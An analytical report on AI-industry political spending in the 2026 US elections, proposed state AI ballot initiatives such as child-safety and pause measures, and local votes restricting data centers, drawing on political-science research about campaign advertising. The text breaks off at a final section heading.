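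Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout. Leading the Future gave a different reason for concentrating on primaries, saying that money does more there to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both explanations could be true, since the donors' departure supports Claypool's and research on advertising supports Leading the Future's.

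### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of AI spending on the Bores race range from $21.3 million to nearly $30 million. The highest include every AI and technology group that took part. Sledge's $21.3 million, for The Intercept, and Bloomberg's figure of about $23 million ($15 million for Bores and $8 million against) both cover only the two main networks. Bloomberg's figure matches Transformer's totals from the filings as of 1 December, which were $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC and $8.16 million from Think Big (Transformer, *Think Big*, 2026).

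Duplicate entries may explain the remaining gap of $1.9 million. Super PACs report a large expenditure within a day or two and again in their regular reports, so a total of the filings has to exclude repeats. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* (2026) lists six digital ad purchases by Jobs and Democracy PAC of $294,142 each within three days in June, and five of $114,285 each on one day. If every such repeat in the list is a duplicate, the total falls by about $2.55 million, to $20.6 million.

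But the repeated entries could also be separate purchases at the same price, and the higher total seems more likely. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending $20.07 million in total through September. If the repeats were duplicates, more than $4 million of that would have gone to something other than supporting or opposing candidates, which is a lot for a super PAC. This check is rough because the $20.07 million includes a payment that the committee later got back, according to its *Miscellaneous Electronic Submission to the FEC* (2026).

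The networks' overall totals differ for another reason. Bloomberg reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, while White's tracker lists $37.3 million. The lower figure matches the network's $27.38 million in spending on congressional primaries plus about $10 million on the general election. It covers only ads and messages for or against federal candidates, so it excludes salaries, any issue ads by the nonprofit, and the more than $2 million the network spent on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Public First's total of $63 million is the group's own figure and presumably also includes more than federal campaign ads. By comparison, Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

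### Why win rates mislead

Bloomberg counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future (85%) and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). These rates mostly measure how each network chose its candidates. A super PAC that backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each had an even chance could expect 42.8 winners (0.97 × 40 + 0.5 × 8) even if its ads changed no votes. That is slightly more than Leading the Future's 41.

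White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives small sums to near-certain winners, partly to buy or reward loyalty and partly to improve its record. Her tracker separates competitive races, which forecasters rate as toss-ups or as leaning towards one party, from safer ones. The day after the election, results were in for 12 competitive races with crypto or AI money, and the side with that money had lost nine.

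That count mixes the two industries. Three of the nine losses, in the Ohio and Texas Senate races and Wisconsin's 1st district, involved only crypto money. White's list gives enough detail to recount the other nine races for AI money alone:

| Race | What the AI money did | Amount | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Backed the Republican | $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Backed the Republican | $1.0 million | Lost |
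| Alabama 2nd district | Backed the Republican in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Backed the Republican | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Backed the Republican | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Backed the Republican | $81,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Backed the Republican in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Backed the Democrat in the primary, then opposed the Republican | $1.6 million | Won |
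| North Carolina 1st district | Backed the Republican in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Opposed the same Republican in November | $612,000 | Won |

AI money was on the losing side in six of the nine races, on the winning side in two and on both sides in North Carolina. About $7.6 million went to losers and $2.5 million to winners. Excluding the money that White places in primaries, the side with AI money lost five of seven races.

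Party explains nearly all the results, so they don't show that AI money hurts a candidate. The super PACs lost seven of the eight races in which they backed Republicans and won both races in which they backed a Democrat or opposed a Republican. In such a strong year for Democrats, the results would have been about the same if the super PACs had spent nothing. Party also explains why stricter regulation appeared to do better than light regulation in these races. The Democrat whom Public First helped in Colorado won, and the Republican it had helped in Alabama lost.

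In a later race in Los Angeles, Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres against Representative Jimmy Gomez and spent additional money attacking him. She won, and because both are Democrats, the national swing can't explain the result. But Gomez had nearly lost to another Democrat before, and a single race can't show what effect the money had.

The super PACs' record in primaries looks better, but it has the same problem. On election night, White counted 88 seats where crypto or AI groups had spent money in the primaries (*Election results*). The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the money went to the winning side. They spent more per seat where the outcome was in doubt, and they lost more often in those seats.

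### What advertising can change

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 randomized experiments on campaign contact in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of contact on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns.

This is probably because primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, don't know many of them, and lose little by switching from one to another. However, most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, while AI groups spent much of their money on television and digital ads.

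Studies of advertising also find small effects, though not always zero. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign to randomly chosen survey respondents. On average, an ad changed the share who said they would vote for a candidate by less than one percentage point. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw examined election results from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. People know less about candidates for lower offices, so an ad is more likely to tell them something new.

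The effects of campaign ads also fade quickly. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomize where and when it ran about $2 million of early advertising. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), they found that the ads raised his support considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

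According to this research, the Bores primary was the kind of race in which money could matter. Think Big's ads could have produced the whole 5,000-vote margin by switching 2,500 voters from Bores to Lasher, at a cost of about $3,300 per voter. But about $19 million went to supporting Bores, much of it in the last two weeks, when it should have had the most effect. Unless the attack ads worked more than twice as well per dollar as the ads supporting him, Bores would have lost by more without the spending on either side. The attacks might have worked better, especially as the later millions on his side probably reached people who had already seen plenty of ads for him, but there is no way to tell from the result.

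### Deterrence

A super PAC can also influence laws without swaying any voters, if legislators fear that it could. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argue that an interest group can threaten to fund a legislator's opponent, and that if the legislator gives in, the group never has to spend the money. Recorded spending may therefore reflect only a small part of the group's influence.

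Suppose a legislator would gain one point in her next primary by sponsoring a strict AI bill, but lose six if a super PAC attacked her. She should sponsor the bill only if she thinks the chance of an attack is below one in six. A group can discourage many legislators by conspicuously attacking one, provided the others believe they could be next.

Many people saw the spending against Bores as a warning to other politicians. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY* describes a suspicion that some in the industry wanted to make an early and brutal example of him. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He added that Public First was sending a signal too, since legislators who lead on AI regulation can now expect its support. That support weakens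 the threat, because a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores also saw about twice as much spent for him.

Leading the Future didn't repeat the attack, either. White's tracker shows that the network spent $8.2 million against candidates across its 50 federal races, nearly all of it in the Bores primary. It therefore spent almost nothing against Scott Wiener or Manny Rutinel, who had worked on state AI laws as ambitious as Bores's. The nonprofit may have run issue ads that these figures leave out, but those would deter legislators only if they noticed them. Someone who studied this record would probably conclude that an attack was unlikely.

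Some politicians whom the network helped publicly disagreed with it. Donalds supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". The network may have chosen these two badly. Examples like these can also only show where deterrence failed, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill doesn't make the news.

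The crypto industry's campaign spending provides a longer record. Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024, and he lost. Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. In 2026 the industry spent more than $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. That seems right for a general election in a good Democratic year, but legislators in safe seats worry more about primaries, where an attack is more dangerous.

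Opinions about AI money differ in the same way. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collective, expects members to be much more frightened of voters than of pro-AI spending. Neither offers evidence of a legislator who changed position because of the money. Greg Abbott and Mike Rogers moved towards restricting data centers, which the industry's money should have discouraged, so Jacquez has the better case on that issue. Voters pay less attention to liability rules or safety audits, so a donor's displeasure could easily matter more there.

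Ads in safe seats may also buy access. Kalla and Broockman tested whether donations do in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), working with a political group that requested meetings at 191 congressional offices. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people coming were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff attended more than three times as often when they expected donors. A super PAC can't give to candidates directly, but a member presumably remembers who paid for half a million dollars of supportive ads.

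Access is most valuable to a group that wants to stop a law. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network therefore needs only 41 senators to block a bill, and most of them could be Republicans who already agree with the network.

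## How a worry about AI becomes a ballot question

In November 2026, 63.2% of Nevada's voters approved a constitutional right to abortion and 62.4% approved a requirement to show identification at the polls. They also elected Aaron Ford governor with 51.5%, although he opposed the identification measure and his Republican opponent supported it. Byrne (2026) compared these unofficial results with similar ones in other states. Since 51.5% and 62.4% add up to 113.9%, at least 13.9% of voters must have chosen both Ford and voter identification, assuming that about the same people voted in both contests. That is more than a quarter of Ford's supporters. Inferring Nevadans' opinion of voter identification from the governor's race would therefore have given the wrong answer.

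A ballot question can reveal whether people support a policy because it lets them vote on that policy without giving up anything else they want. If Michigan had held a separate vote on an AI pause, a voter could have chosen Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted a pause, and still voted against it.

The separation isn't perfect, because voters also notice who supports a measure. In California, a voter ID measure was losing with 41.4% of the vote the day after the election. Riquelmy reports in *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures* that the political scientist James Adams blamed Trump's support for the measure. If Trump campaigned against an AI pause, some Democrats might well vote for it just to oppose him.

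No state voted on AI itself in 2026. Local votes on data centers came closest, as the Cato Institute points out. Several groups tried to put AI measures on statewide ballots, mostly in California, and their attempts show how much happens to a proposal before it reaches voters.

### Drafting and the official title

Anyone can write a California initiative. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed one on AI a week after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on chatbots for children. The initiative reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Alexander Oldham, who had worked in his family's boat-chartering business and had never run a campaign, wrote two initiatives with help from chatbots.

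The drafter also decides how hard the law will be to change. California's legislature needs voters' approval to amend a law they passed as an initiative, unless the initiative says otherwise. Common Sense's text let a simple majority of legislators make changes, while a rival initiative from OpenAI required two-thirds, Ballotpedia reports. One critic told LAist that the two-thirds rule would make it difficult to strengthen the law when new dangers appeared. The rule would also have made the law harder to weaken, so its effect on safety depends on how strict the original text is.

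The state's attorney general then writes the title and summary that people see on the petition, as the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) explains. Sponsors often dislike the result. In 2024, a group wanted to call its measure the "Protect Kids of California Act", but the attorney general titled it "Restrict Rights of Transgender Youth". A judge tentatively ruled in his favor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to limit transgender youth rights fails to qualify* (2024). The measure never reached the ballot, so we don't know how many votes it would have lost because of the title.

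A title can also leave out the most important part of a measure. Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI before his death in 2024, proposed a state board that could stop some AI developers from expanding their systems' capabilities. The California Attorney General's title for the measure, *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), mentions neither AI nor OpenAI. Someone who read only the title could have signed or refused to sign without knowing that the measure concerned AI.

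In a survey experiment, *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that different descriptions of the same measure changed people's votes considerably, but much less when people also learned which groups had endorsed it. Wording therefore has the most influence on votes when a measure is obscure. A well-funded campaign over an AI pause would probably give voters plenty of other cues.

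### Signatures

To qualify for the 2026 ballot, a proposed California law needed 546,651 valid signatures, or 5% of the votes cast in the previous election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needed 874,641. Sponsors get 180 days to collect signatures, but filing deadlines often leave them less time. Counties had to finish checking signatures by 25 June, and the state suggested submitting them by 17 April for a check by random sample, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. OpenAI's initiative received its title on 10 February, so to meet the April date OpenAI would have needed almost 8,300 valid signatures a day for 66 days.

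Ballotpedia (2025) puts the average cost of qualifying a measure in California in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature, or about $8.2 million for a proposed law. Some campaigns spend much more. A health care workers' union spent $31 million to qualify a tax on billionaires in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial billionaire tax will appear on November ballot* (2026). Volunteers can sometimes come close with little money. The 2024 campaign on transgender youth raised only $200,000 and gathered more than 400,000 signatures, but that was too few to qualify. Most measures that reach the ballot have wealthy backers.

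Most proposed initiatives never reach the ballot. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 initiatives since California adopted the process in 1911. Only 19% qualified for the ballot, and voters passed 35% of those, so about one in fifteen proposals became law. Many sponsors presumably never had a serious campaign, so a well-funded group probably has better odds.

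### Legal review

In Ohio, the attorney general reviews a petition before anyone can sign it, and then a Ballot Board decides whether it covers one subject or several. In April 2026, the board voted unanimously to keep a proposed ban on large data centers as one measure. Splitting it would have at least doubled the number of signatures organizers needed, according to WVXU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

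California's constitution also limits an initiative to one subject, though the state's courts accept provisions that are "reasonably germane" to a common theme. Edwards reports in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* that North Dakota's voters adopted a single-subject rule for constitutional amendments in June 2026. An initiative based on the plan of William Lawrence, the Michigan congressional candidate, would be risky under such rules because the plan combined an AI pause with a halt to data centers and a jobs program. An initiative covering only a pause and the agency that ends it would be easier to defend as one subject.

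The rules exist because a vote on a package doesn't show what people think of each part. Suppose 70% of voters favor each of three provisions, and their opinions on the three are unrelated. Only about 34% favor all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The package could pass or fail depending on which provision people care about most, and the vote total wouldn't show which one decided it.

Judges can also remove a measure from the ballot. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that California's Supreme Court took a tax initiative off the 2024 ballot because it was unconstitutional. More often, courts wait until voters have passed a measure before deciding whether the state could enact it, so a campaign can win the vote and then have its law struck down.

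### The campaign and the count

Donors can give unlimited sums to campaigns for and against a ballot measure. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million to pass a California initiative that exempted them from treating drivers as employees. The 2026 campaigns over the billionaire tax (Proposition 40) and two measures that would have nullified it attracted about $425 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax ballot measure trails; California voters reject voter ID* (2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million to the opposition. Fox LA's *California Prop. 40 fails* reports that opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters, and the tax lost.

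Adams doubts that the advertising decided the vote and points to the split among Democrats, whose governor opposed the tax while the state party endorsed it. AI companies might spend similar sums against a measure that stopped their main work. They would also have an easier task than its supporters, because unsure voters tend to vote to keep things as they are, which researchers call status quo bias. Klaus and colleagues describe "no" as the default for Californians in doubt. The defeat of an AI pause would therefore be weaker evidence that people oppose a pause than its passage would be that they want one.

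In California, a ballot measure needs only a simple majority to take effect, unless it conflicts with another measure. Common Sense and OpenAI each wrote into their initiatives that if both passed, the one with more votes would prevail, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). If 55% had approved the stricter measure and 60% the milder one, only the milder one would have taken effect, even though each had majority support. A company that fears a popular measure can therefore propose a weaker but more popular one alongside it. Voters may not notice this tactic. Adams thought that sponsors of the two measures against the billionaire tax had disguised their purpose, and said that he "wasn't sure where to come down".

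### Two questions about the same pause

A campaign that wanted Californians to vote on pausing AI could word the question in very different ways. A vague version might read:

> Should California pause the development of dangerous artificial intelligence until it is safe?

A precise version might read:

> Shall California prohibit using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train any AI model in the state, from 1 January 2029 until a state board adopts safety-testing rules or three years pass, whichever comes first, at an estimated cost to the state of $40 million a year?

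The threshold comes from the Sanders–Casar bill, which *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes as a hard ceiling on computing. The cost is invented, but it falls within state officials' estimate for Ramarao's oversight board of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

A yes vote on the vague question would show that most voters would rather slow down something they consider dangerous than leave it alone. Probably only people who distrust the motives behind the question would vote no. Supporters would include parents who want safer chatbots, people who want to ban superintelligence forever and people who think a few months of testing would be enough. A company could accept the result and still maintain that its own models weren't dangerous. If the question became law, a judge would have to decide what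 "safe" meant.

A yes to the precise question would establish that most voters preferred this law to none, after reading its time limit and cost. The state could enforce the law, and nobody could honestly describe the result as a vote for a permanent ban. But the result wouldn't show that voters understood the threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many. Someone who thought the threshold marked the beginning of superintelligence would have voted for a much broader restriction than they intended.

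A no result would be harder to interpret. Suppose 35% of voters want a permanent ban, 25% want a temporary pause and 40% want neither. A precise question about a temporary pause would get 60% if ban supporters accept it as a first step, but only 25% if they reject it as too weak. A single yes-or-no question can't distinguish these groups, but a ballot with several options can, like the one Sweden used for nuclear power in 1980. Landes makes a similar complaint about Representative Yassamin Ansari. After the election, she demanded a pause, regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and headlines merged the three into a single proposal.

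Campaigners have a reason to prefer the vague wording, since it would probably win more votes. It would suit an advisory question, but it would be a poor choice for a binding law, even for campaigners, because companies could spend years disputing what the law required.

### What a state could make companies do

The precise question covers only training in California, so a company could keep its researchers in San Francisco and train its models in Texas, where developers have already built some of the largest AI data centers.

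A state has more power over what companies sell to its residents. In 2018, Californians approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Pork producers argued that California was regulating other states' farms, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). An AI initiative could likewise ban the sale in California of any model trained above the threshold during the pause, and few developers would want to lose so many customers.

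Even this wouldn't be a complete pause. A company could train a larger model in Texas, use it for its own research and sell it in other states. If the main danger is that a very capable system escapes its developer's control, keeping it off the California market does little to prevent that. Judges might also treat online software differently from pork.

Opponents such as the Cato Institute also argue that a state's rules on AI safety and model development could become national regulation in practice. Texans would then live under a law that only Californians had voted on. That complaint is reasonable, but supporters can answer that Texans are represented in Congress, which can override the law.

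Writing a pause into the state constitution would protect it from the state legislature but not from federal preemption. Congress can override state laws, but an executive order can't do so by itself, so Trump's order of December 2025 instead set up legal challenges to state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. Klaus and colleagues point out that the order suggested leaving child safety to the states. A state vote on child safety would therefore be the safest from federal interference, while a pause on frontier AI would be an obvious target. Child safety is also one of the least disputed AI issues.

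### Giving up an initiative in exchange for a law

California's most successful technology initiative may be one that never went to a vote. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, spent about $3 million qualifying a data privacy measure for the November 2018 ballot. Technology and telephone companies opposed it, and feared that it would pass and that legislators would struggle to amend it afterwards. The legislature offered him a similar law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. He withdrew his initiative on 28 June, the last day he could, after the governor signed the act. The act gave consumers less power to sue than the initiative would have. In 2020 Mactaggart proposed Proposition 24, which strengthened the act, and voters passed it.

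California had allowed such withdrawals since 2014. Sponsors had withdrawn 19 initiatives by 2026, including five that year, according to Ballotpedia. In one case, Uber and a lawyers' association had each qualified a measure against the other, and they withdrew both in a deal.

Both sides can gain from these bargains. A sponsor who gives a measure a 60% chance of passing should consider any law that delivers more than 60% of its benefits, especially since a deal saves the cost of the campaign. Opponents avoid the risk of a strict law that is hard to change. But the threat of a ballot measure has to be credible, which usually means that the sponsor already has the signatures or enough money to get them.

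OpenAI and Common Sense seemed headed for a bargain of this kind. Common Sense's initiative would have prohibited giving children AI products with "unacceptable risk", including certain companion chatbots. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with an initiative that largely repeated existing law. On 9 January 2026 the two announced a joint version, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. It required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and prevent chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. It left out Common Sense's proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

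A coalition of other advocates, including the privacy group EPIC (2026), complained that the deal's initiative was too narrow, limited families' ability to sue and let companies write their own rules. By 12 February, OpenAI had decided not to pursue the initiative, according to a statement from two of its opponents that Fairplay (2026) published. The company didn't formally withdraw it, and EPIC's coalition was still asking it to do so in March. The California Secretary of State lists Common Sense's original petition as having failed on 7 July and OpenAI's on 21 August, both for lack of signatures.

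The legislature passed a set of child-safety bills anyway, and Newsom signed them on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, "Adam's Law", is named after a teenager who killed himself and whose parents are suing OpenAI. It requires independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments, which the joint initiative had also proposed, and OpenAI supported it, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's role in negotiating the law as a sign of its new strategy towards state regulation.

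This resembles the privacy deal, but the initiative's influence is much less certain. Mactaggart had a qualified measure and a deadline that forced legislators to act. By September 2026, no AI initiative remained to withdraw. Lawsuits from bereaved families and the legislature's own earlier bills may have mattered more than the initiative. The result probably suits the initiative's critics better than its passage would have, because legislators can strengthen an ordinary law by a simple majority.

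### The proposals to control AI developers

Three other California initiatives dealt more directly with frontier AI. Ramarao's measure covered companies that, like OpenAI, began as nonprofits and later gave their business a for-profit structure. Critics saw OpenAI's change as a betrayal of its charitable purpose. The measure would have put such companies under a board of seven appointed members, whose approval they would have needed before materially expanding their technology's capabilities. One of Oldham's two measures would have created a commission to license AI companies and "process or deny capability expansion", according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The other covered AI companies that were nonprofits or public benefit corporations, which are businesses with a stated social purpose.

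Oldham withdrew both in February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". The company had discovered that his stepsister worked at Anthropic and asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). Oldham called the family connection a coincidence and said he had only wanted to raise awareness. Anthropic denied any involvement and opposed the measures too.

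Ramarao's campaign published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for money. Her petition failed on 14 August. The state notes on its list when a petition has reached a quarter of its required signatures, and there is no such note for hers, Common Sense's or OpenAI's. This is weak evidence about public opinion, because an unpopular idea with $10 million behind it would probably have got further.

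### The data center petitions in Ohio and Massachusetts

Ohio's campaign for a statewide ban has more public support, but not much money. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group that started in a few mostly rural counties, wants a constitutional amendment against new data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The ban is thought to exempt centers already running or under construction. An industry spokesman told WVXU that the amendment would put the state at "a very competitive disadvantage" (*Proposed amendment to ban huge data centers in Ohio can move*, 2026).

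The group proposing a data center ban amendment in Ohio had about three months to collect 413,487 valid signatures for the 2026 ballot. In each of 44 counties, the signatures had to equal at least 5% of the votes cast in the previous election for governor, according to the Journal-News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*. Qualifying a measure in Ohio typically costs $2 million to $3 million, mostly for professional signature gatherers. After six weeks the volunteers had about 27,000 signatures, The VW Independent's *Data center ballot issue falling short* (2026) reported in May. They missed the deadline and turned to the 2027 ballot.

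The group had around 150,000 signatures by mid-November, one organizer estimated in WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The requirement is 10% of the vote for governor, so high turnout that month will probably raise it above 459,000. The group would then need at least 309,000 more by about the start of July, in the same amount of time it took to collect the first 150,000. Its pace would have to double even if every signature were valid. In March, WVXU reported that campaigners might have to submit nearly 700,000 signatures to get 413,487 valid ones. If the same share were valid under the higher requirement, the pace would have to quadruple.

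A compromise is possible here too. Governor-elect Amy Acton campaigned on a conditional moratorium, but the organizer, Austin Baurichter, said his group's minimum was a full 12-month halt and dismissed Acton's conditions as "political doublespeak". Conserve Ohio has only a third of the signatures it needs and no professional gatherers, so it has little leverage over her so far. Its best chance may be a similar ban in the city of Columbus. That measure would need just over 12,000 signatures to reach the ballot in November 2027, according to WVXU's *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027* (2026).

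The Massachusetts attorney general certified a data center petition for 2028. It would let towns approve a new center only if its power contract protected other customers from higher prices and supplied enough renewable energy, according to The Legal 500's *Initial Massachusetts 2028 Ballot Questions Target Taxes, Technology, And Energy* (2026). Sponsors had until 2 December 2026 to file 74,574 signatures. A petition that meets this target goes to the legislature first, and sponsors must gather more signatures if legislators don't adopt it. CBS News' *Data centers could be focus of Massachusetts ballot question in 2028* describes a Massachusetts campaign to also require approval of each project by two-thirds of a town's voters.

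## The 2026 local votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reports the results for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large industrial projects.

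The measures ranged from permanent bans to questions that bound nobody:

| Type of measure | Contests | Where | Answer that favored limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Yes |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Yes |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Yes |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Yes |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Yes |
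| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Yes |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Yes |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | No |
| Rezoning land for data centers | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | No |
| Allowing data centers in one area | 1 | Nevada | No |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio | No |
| Reviews of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Yes (limits lost) |

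Some of the partial bans allow small data centers. In Ottawa, Kansas, 71.85% of voters approved a ten-year ban on centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*. Margins were larger in two Ohio votes, with 79% for a ban on large facilities in Sunbury and 87% for restrictions in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

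### The votes before and after 3 November

Voters backed limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year. On 7 April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed what Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls the first measure of its kind. It requires the city to get voters' approval before creating a tax increment district that costs more than $10 million. Such a district pays for the roads and utilities that serve a development with the extra property tax the development is expected to bring in. The vote was 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

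In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centers in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). In August, Wrightstown, Wisconsin, held an advisory vote on whether the village should support a large data center, and residents voted against it by 1,033 to 151. Many of them said the question was their main reason for voting in the primary, according to NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center development*.

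In August, Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* (2026) reported that at least eight local measures had qualified for 2026 ballots, and by November there were 50.

The industry then won in Clarksville, Arkansas. The city council had approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data center, and opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote. *Arkansas voters face a $55 billion decision over a massive data center* (Ghost, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 1 December. About 65% of roughly 1,006 voters supported the bonds, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer, Serverfarm, has to repay the bonds and gets a 65% property tax abatement from the city for 30 years.

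Debra Hobbs, who had helped organize the petition, thought Serverfarm had won people over by spending money in the community. The company had given $150,000 to the local schools and opened an office in the city. A state legislator who backed the project said some residents had changed their minds after talking with neighbors, officials and the company. Both accounts are plausible, but only about one in nine of the city's roughly 9,000 residents voted. Construction had also begun months earlier, so rejecting the bonds might not have stopped the project.

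Limits have won 46 of the 49 contests decided so far in 2026, counting Clarksville's two ordinances separately. Mandan, North Dakota, where Stark Power is proposing a $3.4 billion project, will vote on a ban on large data centers on 15 December, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

### Why the totals differ

News reports give several totals, partly because they count different things. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* counts 21 defeats for the industry in Ohio, while WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts 18 places. The figures match if Wilmington's votes on four parcels of land are counted as one. The Cato Institute says that 21 restrictive measures passed in Ohio, but voters passed 15 restrictive measures and defeated six that favored data centers.

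For the whole year, *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites at least 50 measures. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, 41 on election day and six earlier, and three more were scheduled for December.

The counts for 3 November itself also vary. Redbud Consulting, a research firm, found at least 45 measures, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, and WOWO cites an Ohio Capital Journal count of 47, with two results still undecided. Trackers have to decide what counts as a vote on data centers, and WVXU includes recalls among Ohio's measures. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. Adding these three recalls to Ballotpedia's 41 measures would give 44, so they may explain most of the gap with Redbud's count.

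Doering (2026) posted a newspaper column in *Jack Karns* that gives a total of 141 initiatives in ten states. Ballotpedia's list has 41 contests, also in ten states, so 141 is probably a misprint.

### What the pattern rules out

Most voters apparently understood which answer would restrict data centers and chose it. Limits won 27 of the 28 contests in which they required a yes vote and all 13 in which they required a no vote. A tendency to approve whatever is on the ballot would not explain why the Wilmington rezonings failed, nor would status quo bias explain why the bans passed.

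A broader preference for leaving the town as it is fits the results better. A ban on data centers and a refusal to rezone farmland for one both leave the fields as they are. Someone who would object equally to a warehouse or a prison on the same land could have voted for limits in all 41 contests without having any opinion about AI, so not every vote for a ban should be treated as a vote about technology. This preference probably isn't the whole explanation, since Gallup found much more opposition to local data centers than to nuclear power plants, which also change a landscape.

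### Ohio, advisory questions and the choice of places

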